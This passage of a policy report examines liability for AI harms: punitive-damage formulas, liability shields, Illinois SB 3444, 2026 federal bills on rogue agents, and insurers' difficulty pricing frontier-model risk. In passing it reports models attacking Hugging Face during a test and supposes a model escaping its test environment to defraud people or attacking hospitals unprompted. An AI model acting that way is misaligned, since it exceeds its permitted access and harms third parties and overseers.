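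Strict liability is still less uncertain than negligence, because courts would not have to assess the developer's precautions. A legislature could remove most of the remaining uncertainty by naming hospitals, listing the losses that count and adding a rule on crimes.

### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes deterring judgment-proof developers by making them pay for the risk of a disaster earlier, when their model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), he argues for three changes that would make AI companies answer for catastrophic risks and for how their systems behave.

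The payment would take the form of *punitive damages*, money that a court awards on top of compensation. Courts normally reserve these for malicious or reckless defendants. Weil would drop that condition and calculate the amount like this:

punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of a compensable warning case

*Uninsurable harm* is harm too large for the developer or its insurers to pay for. A *warning case* is a smaller accident whose victims can sue and collect damages.

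Suppose the developer's model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone shut down hospitals across the whole country, which would cause $500 billion of uninsurable harm. The expected harm is $500 billion ÷ 1,000 = $500 million. If there was also a 25% chance of a smaller attack like the one in the hospital case, the punitive damages would be $500 million ÷ 0.25 = $2 billion. Before release, the developer would face a 25% chance of paying $2 billion, an expected payment equal to the expected harm. It would therefore have reason to spend up to $500 million to remove the danger.

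The formula works less well when warnings are rare. If the chance of a smaller attack were only 5%, the damages would be $10 billion. A developer with $5 billion in assets could expect to pay at most 5% of $5 billion, or $250 million, so it would ignore at least half the risk. The formula can't deter a disaster that would come with no warning.

The smaller harm also has to resemble the disaster. If a model gives someone bad tax advice, its developer shouldn't owe billions in damages just because the model might also have helped someone cause a pandemic. Improving the tax advice would not reduce the risk of a pandemic.

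American courts might not allow such awards without a change in the law. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $2 billion would pass that test in the hospital case, where it is five times the $400 million loss. It would almost certainly fail if the warning had been an attack on one clinic that cost $1 million. Some states, including California and New York, don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so a developer there would have to pay them itself.

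A court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that may never happen, although it would have a real accident to study, which a regulator on release day would not. But nobody can know the amount of damages in advance, so Weil's proposal fits better as an addition to assigned liability than as a way of assigning it.

### Trout's limited and exclusive liability

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) starts from nuclear law, in which one operator pays for all damage up to a limit. He proposes that frontier developers have limited, strict and exclusive liability for *critical AI occurrences*, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He would also require them to insure this liability.

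Exclusive liability means that victims can claim only from the developer, even if a deployer or cloud provider was careless. The advantage is that only one company needs to insure the risk. If the developer, the deployer and the cloud provider could each owe $300 million for the same attack, each would need its own policy, and insurers would have to provide $900 million of cover. With exclusive liability, one policy for $300 million would be enough.

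The disadvantage is that deployers no longer have to worry about lawsuits, so they may take less care. A developer could respond by writing safety conditions into its contracts and cutting off customers who break them. This should work for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not for one that people have downloaded.

The limit makes the amount of insurance predictable. It costs victims little if the developer couldn't have paid more anyway, but a lot if the developer is rich. With a limit of $300 million, the victims of the hospital attack would collect $300 million from the developer's insurer and nothing from the deployer, leaving them $100 million short. Under the ARCH Act, they could pursue the developer for the rest.

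Trout's definition of the hazard has an advantage over the ARCH Act's thresholds, because an event can qualify even if its actual losses are small. A court might accept that an agent able to shut down one hospital network could easily have shut down 40. However, the court would have to decide what could easily have happened, which is harder than counting deaths.

### The federal bills of October 2026

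The Trump administration favours relying on existing liability laws over introducing new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks argue that the existing laws would be more effective, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Legal experts told Eastland that these laws may not be strong enough. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that nobody might be liable.

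Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act to deal with this. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and impose civil and criminal liability. Murphy has said executives could go to jail.

*US Senators Push AI Agent Liability Bill* (Yeh, 2026) describes a bill that sets different standards for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent in a way that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew or should have known that its agent could hack.

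Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley spoke of "reckless" design when he announced the bill. But a test based on reasonable safeguards and what a developer should have known is much closer to negligence, which is easier to prove than recklessness and is an unusually low standard for sending someone to prison.

At a Senate hearing, Hawley gave the example of a product that crashes a hospital emergency room. The developer could hardly deny knowing that its model could hack if its own tests had shown this, so the trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. That would also be the question under negligence law, though the bill might help the hospital network in other ways. The existing hacking law counts revenue lost through an interruption of service as a loss, so the network might recover its lost income. That law currently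 bars civil claims over negligently designed software, so the bill would have to override the bar for AI agents.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed a strict liability rule that, according to Stanciuc, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Targeted News Service reported that she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act) on 7 October. Members of Congress use discussion drafts to get comments before introducing a bill. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes the proposal as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm.

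A week earlier, at the hearing where Hawley spoke, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers. Ohm thinks ordinary tort law is flexible enough to deal with many AI cases, but that hacking laws may fail because legislators wrote the intent requirements in those laws for human criminals.

The hospital network would fit Trahan's description of a third party harmed by an agent. Unlike the Hawley-Murphy bill, her rule would not require the network to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable. The developer's best remaining argument would be that the stranger, not the agent, committed the misconduct.

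## Shielding developers in exchange for safety duties

Strict liability establishes in advance that the developer pays. A legislature can instead decide in advance to protect developers from some claims if they take the safety measures it specifies. Such a law is called a *liability shield*, or safe harbour.

A liability shield can assign liability as clearly as strict liability does. If a shielded developer owes nothing for a customer's crime, the criminal is liable for all of the harm, and the victim bears whatever the criminal can't pay. This arrangement would satisfy a rule that required only that liability be assigned. The SAFETY Act requires the sellers it protects to carry insurance, but the main AI proposals have no such condition.

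### The argument from general-purpose tools

The usual case for protecting developers is that a model is a tool, and toolmakers aren't liable for other people's crimes. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, writes in a passage quoted by Willison (2024) that a developer can't ensure that nobody ever uses its model for harm, any more than the maker of a web browser or a calculator can. If developers were held liable, he argues, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could build models. Howard would instead regulate risky uses of AI, in areas such as health care and critical infrastructure.

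Rules of that kind would do little in the hospital case, because the model's user was the stranger, not the hospital network. The stranger would have ignored any rule about using the model, and was using it through an agent that had nothing to do with health care.

Dean Ball (2025), a policy researcher who later advised the White House on AI, compares AI to telephones, electricity and railways in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A victim of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, but an electricity company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire. Courts normally limit liability to foreseeable harm, but Ball doubts that this rule would narrow liability much for a machine with human-level intelligence, since intelligence plays a part in everything people do.

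He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part.

The telephone comparison is only partly convincing. A phone company only carries the fraudster's voice, whereas a model that finds and exploits a hospital's security flaws does the skilled part of the crime. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for such attacks and stop them. Ball himself points out that many of these protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the United States, and he wants AI developers to accept safety duties in return for their protection.

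The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is much less keen on such duties. It invests in AI startups, so it stands to gain from rules that spare them lawsuits. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which a16z published, instead says the firm wants an AI market that the public will still trust in 10 to 20 years, because its funds run that long. The guide treats audits and certification as weak substitutes for punishing harmful use. It proposes that courts presume users are liable for what they prompt a model to produce. A victim could overcome the presumption if the developer was clearly responsible, for instance by designing the product to break the law. The guide also suggests caps on damages, a time limit on claims that starts when the product goes on sale, and making each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault.

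In the hospital case, the presumption would place responsibility on the stranger, who can't pay. Even if the victims overcame it, they could collect only the developer's share of the loss, or less if a cap applied.

Supporters of developer liability reply that the law should make the *least-cost avoider* pay, meaning whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The guide accepts that developers are better placed than users to change a model's design, but warns that liable developers would make their models refuse too many requests, much as Ramakrishnan warns about strict liability. The warning is less convincing for negligence liability, which doesn't require precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent. And if courts presumed that users were liable, developers might skip even cheap precautions, such as checking the identity of people who ask for attack tools.

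### Ball's licensed certifiers

Under Ball's proposal, a legislature would create a commission to license private certifiers, which would have to be technically competent and independent of the AI industry. Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose any certifier or none. Certifiers would audit participating developers once a year, and as long as a developer kept its certificate, nobody could sue it in tort over other people's misuse of its models.

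The protection would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not block claims under statutes, such as consumer protection laws, or claims over the developer's own use of a model. For example, if a model escaped from its developer's test environment and defrauded people, the victims could still sue the developer. The protection would therefore probably not have covered OpenAI when its models attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

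Ball prefers certifiers to courts for practical reasons. Without certifiers, he argues, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real safety standards, based on whichever accidents reached them. He also notes that only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. But that scheme pays people who can't sue, and Ball's proposal has no equivalent, so victims who couldn't sue would get nothing.

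If the developer in the hospital case had a certificate, it would owe nothing unless the victims could prove gross negligence or worse. Without that proof, they could collect at most $5 million from the deployer and would bear the other $395 million themselves, even though the developer had $300 million of insurance. Ball suggests that lawmakers could weaken or remove the protection for the worst incidents, such as those with at least $500 million of property damage, but the hospital attack would fall below that threshold.

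Certifiers might also compete to be lenient, because developers would choose their own certifier and one that demanded less could win more business. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection. Suppose developers A and B both pick the most lenient certifier, and B's model causes a disaster. If the commission revoked the certifier's licence, A would lose its protection too, even if its own models were safe, so A has a reason to avoid that certifier.

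This threat deters developers only if they expect the commission to carry it out. There are so few frontier developers that one certifier might cover most of them, in which case revoking its licence would expose much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a blunt instrument for serious misconduct, and developers might assume the commission would never use it. He doesn't specify whether the victims of B's disaster could sue once B had lost its shield. If they couldn't, revocation would help only the victims of later accidents.

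A certifier can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and a certified developer, unlike a strictly liable one, has little reason to do more than the standard requires. Ball hopes that rival certifiers will invent better tests, partly by using AI to design and run them. They might, but only if developers prefer thorough certifiers to cheap ones.

Ball thinks the industry could unite behind a federal shield, which he calls the "lowest-hanging fruit" in an article reproduced on the California State Senate's *In The News* page. In the same article, a co-founder of Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, suggests that other states could copy a California bill for voluntary panels to test AI programs.

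### Illinois SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill better known as SB 3444, offered developers a shield in return for much lighter duties. It applied only to "critical harm", which meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion of damage to property. The harm also had to happen in one of two ways:

- a frontier model caused or materially enabled it through the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
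- a frontier model, with no meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would not be liable for critical harm if it had published a safety protocol and a report on the model's test results, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness roughly means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a developer that had published both documents would not be liable if it had only been careless.

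The publishing condition was easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests and safeguards, which the developer could redact in part and no independent party had to check. The protocol also had to describe how the developer would monitor a deployed model, but the shield required the developer to follow the protocol only "prior to the release". A developer that stopped monitoring the day after release would apparently have kept its protection.

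The bill also excused a developer from publishing anything about a new model if the developer didn't reasonably foresee a material difference from a model it had already evaluated. A developer could therefore release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody expected, publish no new documents, and keep the full liability shield. With general-purpose models, this is when victims most need someone to pay.

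Developers could also qualify by other routes, such as agreeing to follow the European Union's safety requirements or letting a federal agency evaluate their models. The bill deemed a developer that took one of these routes to have complied with the whole subsection, including its condition about recklessness. Read literally, the bill might have protected even a reckless developer, though a court would probably have rejected that reading.

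SB 3444's thresholds are almost the same as those in the ARCH Act but have the opposite effect. Under SB 3444, once a hundredth person had died, the victims' families could have been barred from claiming even if they proved negligence. Ball's optional limit would also do the opposite of SB 3444, removing developers' protection for the largest disasters and keeping it for smaller ones.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who criticised the bill. Anat Lior said the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar "very low" for developers. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible".

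### The hospital attack under SB 3444

SB 3444 would not have shielded the developer from claims over the hospital attack. The eight injuries are far below the bill's threshold of 100, and the $400 million is well below its $1 billion threshold for property damage, even if all of it counts. The victims could still sue for negligence or over a defective product, but they would face the difficulties those claims involve.

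But a developer could end up better off because its model hurt more people, which the bill shouldn't allow. Suppose the stranger's method spreads and the same losses occur at one hospital network after another. Twelve attacks would injure 96 people, and the developer could owe up to $4.8 billion. A thirteenth would bring the number of injured people to 104. The bill doesn't specify whether the attacks would be counted together, but if they were, and all the injuries were serious, the developer could then argue that it owed nothing to anyone.

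The developer would also have to show that the agent acted with "no meaningful human intervention". This would reverse the usual arguments in a negligence case, where the developer blames the stranger and the victims blame the model. The developer would argue that the agent planned and carried out the attacks by itself, and the victims would argue that the stranger ordered them. The shield would not apply if a court decided that one typed instruction was meaningful intervention, as it might.

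If the agent had attacked the hospitals without any instruction, the developer's claim to the shield would be much stronger. Yet the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers a developer most likely to be liable in that situation. Ball's proposal would probably give the opposite results, because it protects developers from liability for misuse by customers, and an unprompted attack involves no such misuse.

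### What became of the bill

OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), a company spokesperson said OpenAI supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, who testified for the company, warned against inconsistent state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Even its sponsor, the Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham, thought it highly unlikely that the final version would include sweeping relief for developers.

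In May, OpenAI changed its position. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reproduces a report that quotes Niedermeyer's new written testimony: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to common safety standards, and had said nothing about the shield. This explanation is slightly odd, because the shield was the bill's main provision.

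The bill never became law. Its official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists no committee vote. The last entry, dated 22 May, is the bill's return to the Assignments Committee, where bills often stall after missing a deadline.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed another bill, SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says large frontier developers will need an annual independent audit from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, so victims can't sue a developer for breaking it. Presumably they can still bring an ordinary negligence claim and use a bad audit as evidence.

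Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Politico during the debate that compulsory insurance would be "a decent step", because it would push insurers to work out what the risks are. Combining a shield with insurance would at least leave victims with a policy to claim against, provided the shield allowed claims up to the policy's limit.

### The federal dispute of autumn 2026

In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a federal liability shield for AI labs. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that he accused the labs of warning about a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government to protect them from liability. He called this good business for the labs and bad business for the American people, and said the labs "can slow down any time they want to".

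Bessent and David Sacks both prefer existing liability law, which preserves victims' claims but doesn't establish in advance who would win. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum, of the Center for a New American Security, who considers it unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share the responsibility. On 9 October a new White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm". A task force can't give victims a right to sue by issuing a statement, even one that sounds like strict liability.

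Some members of Congress wanted to extend developers' liability through the Hawley-Murphy bill and Trahan's CLAIM Act. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different kind of bill, which would let the government block the release of certain models it considered unsafe. The developer could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, who would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

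This would be a release gate based on safety, not on whether anyone can pay for harm. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue a developer for breaching the duty of care, and how far the bill would override state AI laws. Most American tort law is state law, so if the override extended to negligence claims, the bill could shield developers from liability even if nobody described it that way.

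Anthropic drafted a federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The hospital attack would meet neither threshold. A model that could attack 40 such networks would meet both, but the government would have to prove this before an attack happened.

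The draft would make it difficult for the Commerce Department to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and that the court would not defer to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft didn't also tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market.

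Hashim describes no shield against damages in Anthropic's draft. But the draft would override state frontier AI laws, including those in California and Illinois, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It would also require outside evaluations but let evaluators certify themselves. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome audits". By contrast, Ball's certifiers could lose their licences, as could evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. Hashim considers that bill much stronger overall, though he prefers Anthropic's draft on some points, such as its required security measures.

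The leak put Anthropic on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). The company promised to revise the draft, and its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, reports that they plan to require independent testing of advanced AI systems and may clarify when AI companies are responsible for harm. It names no bill, and "clarify" could mean anything from shielding developers to holding them strictly liable. Any bill would need either enough votes to override a veto or the signature of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

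## Asking insurers to price a frontier model

Bullock's case for compulsory insurance assumes that insurers can work out how risky a frontier model is if they are required to. *Underwriters*, the people at an insurer who decide which risks to accept and at what price, assess bakeries and delivery vans every day. They can estimate the risk of a bakery fire because such fires happen often enough to leave a record, and almost never destroy all the insured bakeries at once.

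### How an underwriter sets a premium

An underwriter starts with the *expected loss*, which is the likely number of claims in a year multiplied by their average cost. If a bakery has a 1 in 200 chance each year of a fire that would cost $400,000, its expected loss is $2,000. An insurer that charged every bakery only its expected loss would sooner or later run out of money, so the underwriter adds extra charges, called *loadings*:

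premium = expected loss + expenses and profit + loading for uncertainty + cost of capital.

The loading for uncertainty covers the chance that the estimate is wrong. The cost of capital is the return investors want on the money an insurer must keep in reserve for a bad year.

The amount of capital an insurer needs depends on whether claims arrive at the same time. Suppose 1,000 firms each buy $1 million of cover against failures of their AI systems, and each has a 1% chance of losing the full $1 million in a year. In one case, the firms use different systems that fail independently. In the other, they all use the same model, which has a 1% chance of developing a fault that hits every firm at once. Investors want 8% a year on the capital they put at risk.

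| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a bad year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $10 million | $990 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $0.8 million | $79.2 million |
| Premium per firm, before other loadings | $10,800 | $89,200 |

If the firms' failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 1 in 500, so $20 million is nearly always enough to cover them. If the firms share a model, there are either no claims or a thousand. Each firm's expected loss is $10,000 in both cases, but the premium is about eight times as high when the claims arrive together.

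Adding customers helps an insurer only if their failures are independent. With 2,000 such customers, it would need about $14 million of capital, less than twice as much as before. If all 2,000 used the same model, it would need twice as much.

AI risks probably lie between these extremes, since most faults in a model would affect only some of the firms that use it. But the market is concentrated. Over 80% of deployments rely on just three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report on insuring AI agents by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues.

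Uncertainty can raise the price as much as correlation does. Suppose an underwriter thought the developer's $300 million policy in the hospital case had a 2% chance each year of being used up by a single attack. The expected annual loss would be $6 million. But if the chance could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, the expected loss could be from $600,000 to $60 million. When several insurers estimate a probability this uncertain, the developer will buy from the one with the lowest estimate, which is likely to be too low. A careful underwriter knows this, and either adds a large margin or declines to quote.

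### Nine tests of insurability

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. The Geneva Association (2025), a think tank for the insurance industry, applied them to generative AI in an October report:

| Criterion | What an insurer needs | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that happen by chance | Without good ways to validate AI systems, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
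| Maximum possible loss | A worst case that insurers can afford | **Fails:** faulty or malicious code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss | Typical claims of a manageable, predictable size | **Fails:** incidents can be very costly, and their cost varies widely |
| Loss frequency | Enough claims to estimate how often they occur | There is little data so far |
| Information asymmetry | Knowledge of the risk close to the customer's own | **Fails:** insurers struggle to verify how customers manage their AI |
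| Adequate premiums | A price that covers the risk and that customers can afford | Uncertainty may price out small businesses |
| Coverage limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer them |
| Public policy | Cover that society finds acceptable | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
| Legal permissibility | Law clear enough to define the risk | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

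*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the Geneva Association's summary of the report, singles out the same three failures. CSIS's main discussion also matches the original report, but its key judgments mistakenly replace average loss with loss frequency. The mistake matters because the Geneva Association expects enough claims in the medium term to estimate their frequency. That problem may therefore be solved with time, but the worst-case loss will remain just as large.

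The association describes its ratings as subjective and open to debate. The ratings also concern the millions of businesses that use generative AI. Frontier developers would probably score worse, because an insurer can't spread risk across a handful of companies that sell similar products.

CSIS uses four cases to show how much losses can vary in size: an Air Canada chatbot's invented refund policy, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars; a $25 million deepfake fraud against the engineering firm Arup; a $110 million defamation claim against Google; and Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CSIS attributes all four to AI that confidently generates false content. That is doubtful for two of them, because criminals made the deepfake on purpose and the settlement was over copied books. An underwriter would price these as separate risks, each of which might be more predictable than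 the whole list suggests.

Information asymmetry creates two problems for insurers. A firm may take less care once it is insured (*moral hazard*), and the firms with the riskiest systems may be the keenest to buy cover (*adverse selection*). In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, firms that had already suffered serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in insurance, which hints at adverse selection.

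CSIS considers this the most fundamental of the three failures and argues that the others become easier to fix once insurers can see what their customers are doing. That is plausible for average loss but less so for maximum possible loss, because even an insurer that knew everything about a model couldn't pay for a $500 billion disaster.

The same survey found that over 90% of businesses wanted insurance for AI risks, and that more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. An extra 10% might cover a chatbot's occasional mistakes, but it is far less than insurers would need to add to premiums for losses that hit many policyholders at once.

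### What insurers sell, and what they exclude

Many businesses have some insurance against AI failures under general policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this *silent cover*, and they dislike it because they collect no premium for the extra risk. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, silent cover made up over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents.

Insurers have begun to remove coverage for generative AI from general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. Its optional exclusions for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies them as forms CG 40 47 and CG 40 48. An insurer that adds CG 40 47 to a general liability policy stops covering claims "arising out of generative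 artificial intelligence".

More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. One of the broadest exclusions, from W. R. Berkley, applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If the deployer in the hospital case had a policy with that wording, its insurer could refuse to pay as soon as a victim alleged that AI was involved. AIG, however, said it had no current plans to use the exclusions it had obtained.

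Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and concluded that insurers are choosing which AI risks to cover rather than refusing them all. Munich Re promotes cover for models whose performance declines over time, while Coalition covers the response to deepfakes. Leung and colleagues relied largely on insurers' public statements, so they may overstate what the policies would pay. The only problem they consider really new is that a fault in one company's model could cause losses for the customers of many insurers at once.

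Specialist AI policies have limits of $25 million to $50 million, which would cover at most an eighth of the loss in the hospital case. By comparison, a large company can buy billions of dollars of cover for its property, according to CSIS.

Developers can get somewhat more cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained its cover of up to $300 million through the broker Aon. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity for the companies that build frontier models. He explained that insurers can't afford a shared fault, like the one in the first table.

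Anthropic raised the same problem in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the filing warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), the filing also warned that a catastrophe could cause losses beyond insurers' "capacity or expertise".

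This warning is about insurers in general and doesn't show how much cover Anthropic has. Companies also write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so they tend to list everything that could go wrong without estimating how likely it is. But the distinction between capacity and expertise is useful, because an insurer may understand the risk and lack the money to cover it, or have the money and not know what to charge.

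### Tests in place of a claims history

Trout and colleagues think insurers can acquire the expertise without waiting for years of claims. A record of past claims would soon be out of date anyway, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. Trout and colleagues predict that large businesses will be able to buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

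Trout and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI agents. Other co-authors work for Aon, the insurers QBE and Generali, Anthropic and OpenAI, though according to the report, they don't all endorse every claim in it. These companies would gain from a larger market for AI insurance, so the prediction deserves some caution.

The report's pricing formula is roughly

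premium = severity × probability × exposure × adjustments ÷ (1 − profit margin).

*Severity* is the cost of a failure. An underwriter can estimate it partly from similar human mistakes, since bad financial advice costs a client about the same whoever gives it. The insurer can find out how bad a failure could get through *red teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make the system do harm. The insurer estimates *probability* by running performance tests that simulate the system's ordinary work and counting the failures. *Exposure* is how much the customer uses the system, which an insurer could measure by counting requests instead of guessing from the customer's revenue.

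Suppose a dental practice's booking agent makes a mistake that would cost $500 in 3 of 10,000 simulated calls. If the practice gets 20,000 calls a year, it can expect six such mistakes and a loss of $3,000. The underwriter might take off 10% for good safeguards, add 30% for the risk that the same fault affects other customers, and aim for a 20% profit margin. The premium would then be $3,000 × 0.9 × 1.3 ÷ 0.8, or about $4,390.

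The discount for safeguards could be larger. Trout and colleagues note that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. A discount of that size gives a customer a good reason to fix problems before they cause a claim.

A yearly questionnaire wouldn't keep up with systems that change every month, so the report recommends repeating the tests, for example every quarter, and auditing the customer's other safeguards once a year. Later, model developers could send insurers data on how customers use their models, such as whether a customer has switched off the content filter.

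The report also proposes that insurers pool their records of incidents and near misses. Its best precedent is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists and their insurers studied confidential malpractice claims to find out what was killing patients. Anaesthetists who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15% to 25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many people attribute much of the decline to the project and similar efforts by insurers.

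### Where the tests run out

These methods should work well for the dental practice but are much less useful for a frontier developer, as the report partly concedes. Most of its advice is for businesses that build on frontier models, and it suggests that their insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model. That exclusion protects an insurer from a thousand claims at once, but the deployer's policy would then not cover the developer's mistakes. In the hospital case, the deployer's insurer would have a reason to blame the model, and without detailed logs it might be impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's software was at fault.

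Performance tests also can't measure very rare events. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Suppose a model handles a billion requests a year, and an insurer wants to be 95% confident that it will enable a disaster no more than once in 50 years. That is one disaster in 50 billion requests, so the insurer would need about 150 billion tests without a failure. After 10,000 such tests, it could rule out only rates above about 300,000 disasters a year.

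In practice, testers would concentrate on the most dangerous requests, which is far more efficient but makes their results hard to turn into a probability. If red-teamers break a model's safeguards in 40 hours, an underwriter learns that a determined criminal could probably do the same, but not how many criminals will try or how many of those will target a hospital. Trout and colleagues accept that insurers "will always struggle to control or price" criminal misuse.

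By the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's rough count, AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use of AI grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per use fell by around 80% over the period. But the worst incidents became more serious, from a false refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Fewer failures per use would reduce the expected loss, but worse ones would increase the capital an insurer needs, so the premium could still rise.

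Nuclear insurance is an encouraging precedent for using informed judgement to price disasters when there is very little data. Nuclear insurers once estimated that a serious reactor incident would happen about once in 400 years of operation, while a government report from the same period put it at once in 20,000. According to Trout and colleagues, a later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. However, nuclear insurers could inspect the reactor, and insurers of a frontier model may not be able to examine it in a comparable way.

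### Models that underwriters cannot inspect

An underwriter may not be able to test a frontier model. Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, raised this problem after Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) summarises its argument that if independent testers can't examine the most capable models, insurers will have to price cover without knowing how risky those models are. Insurers usually respond to such uncertainty by charging higher premiums, narrowing cover or both.

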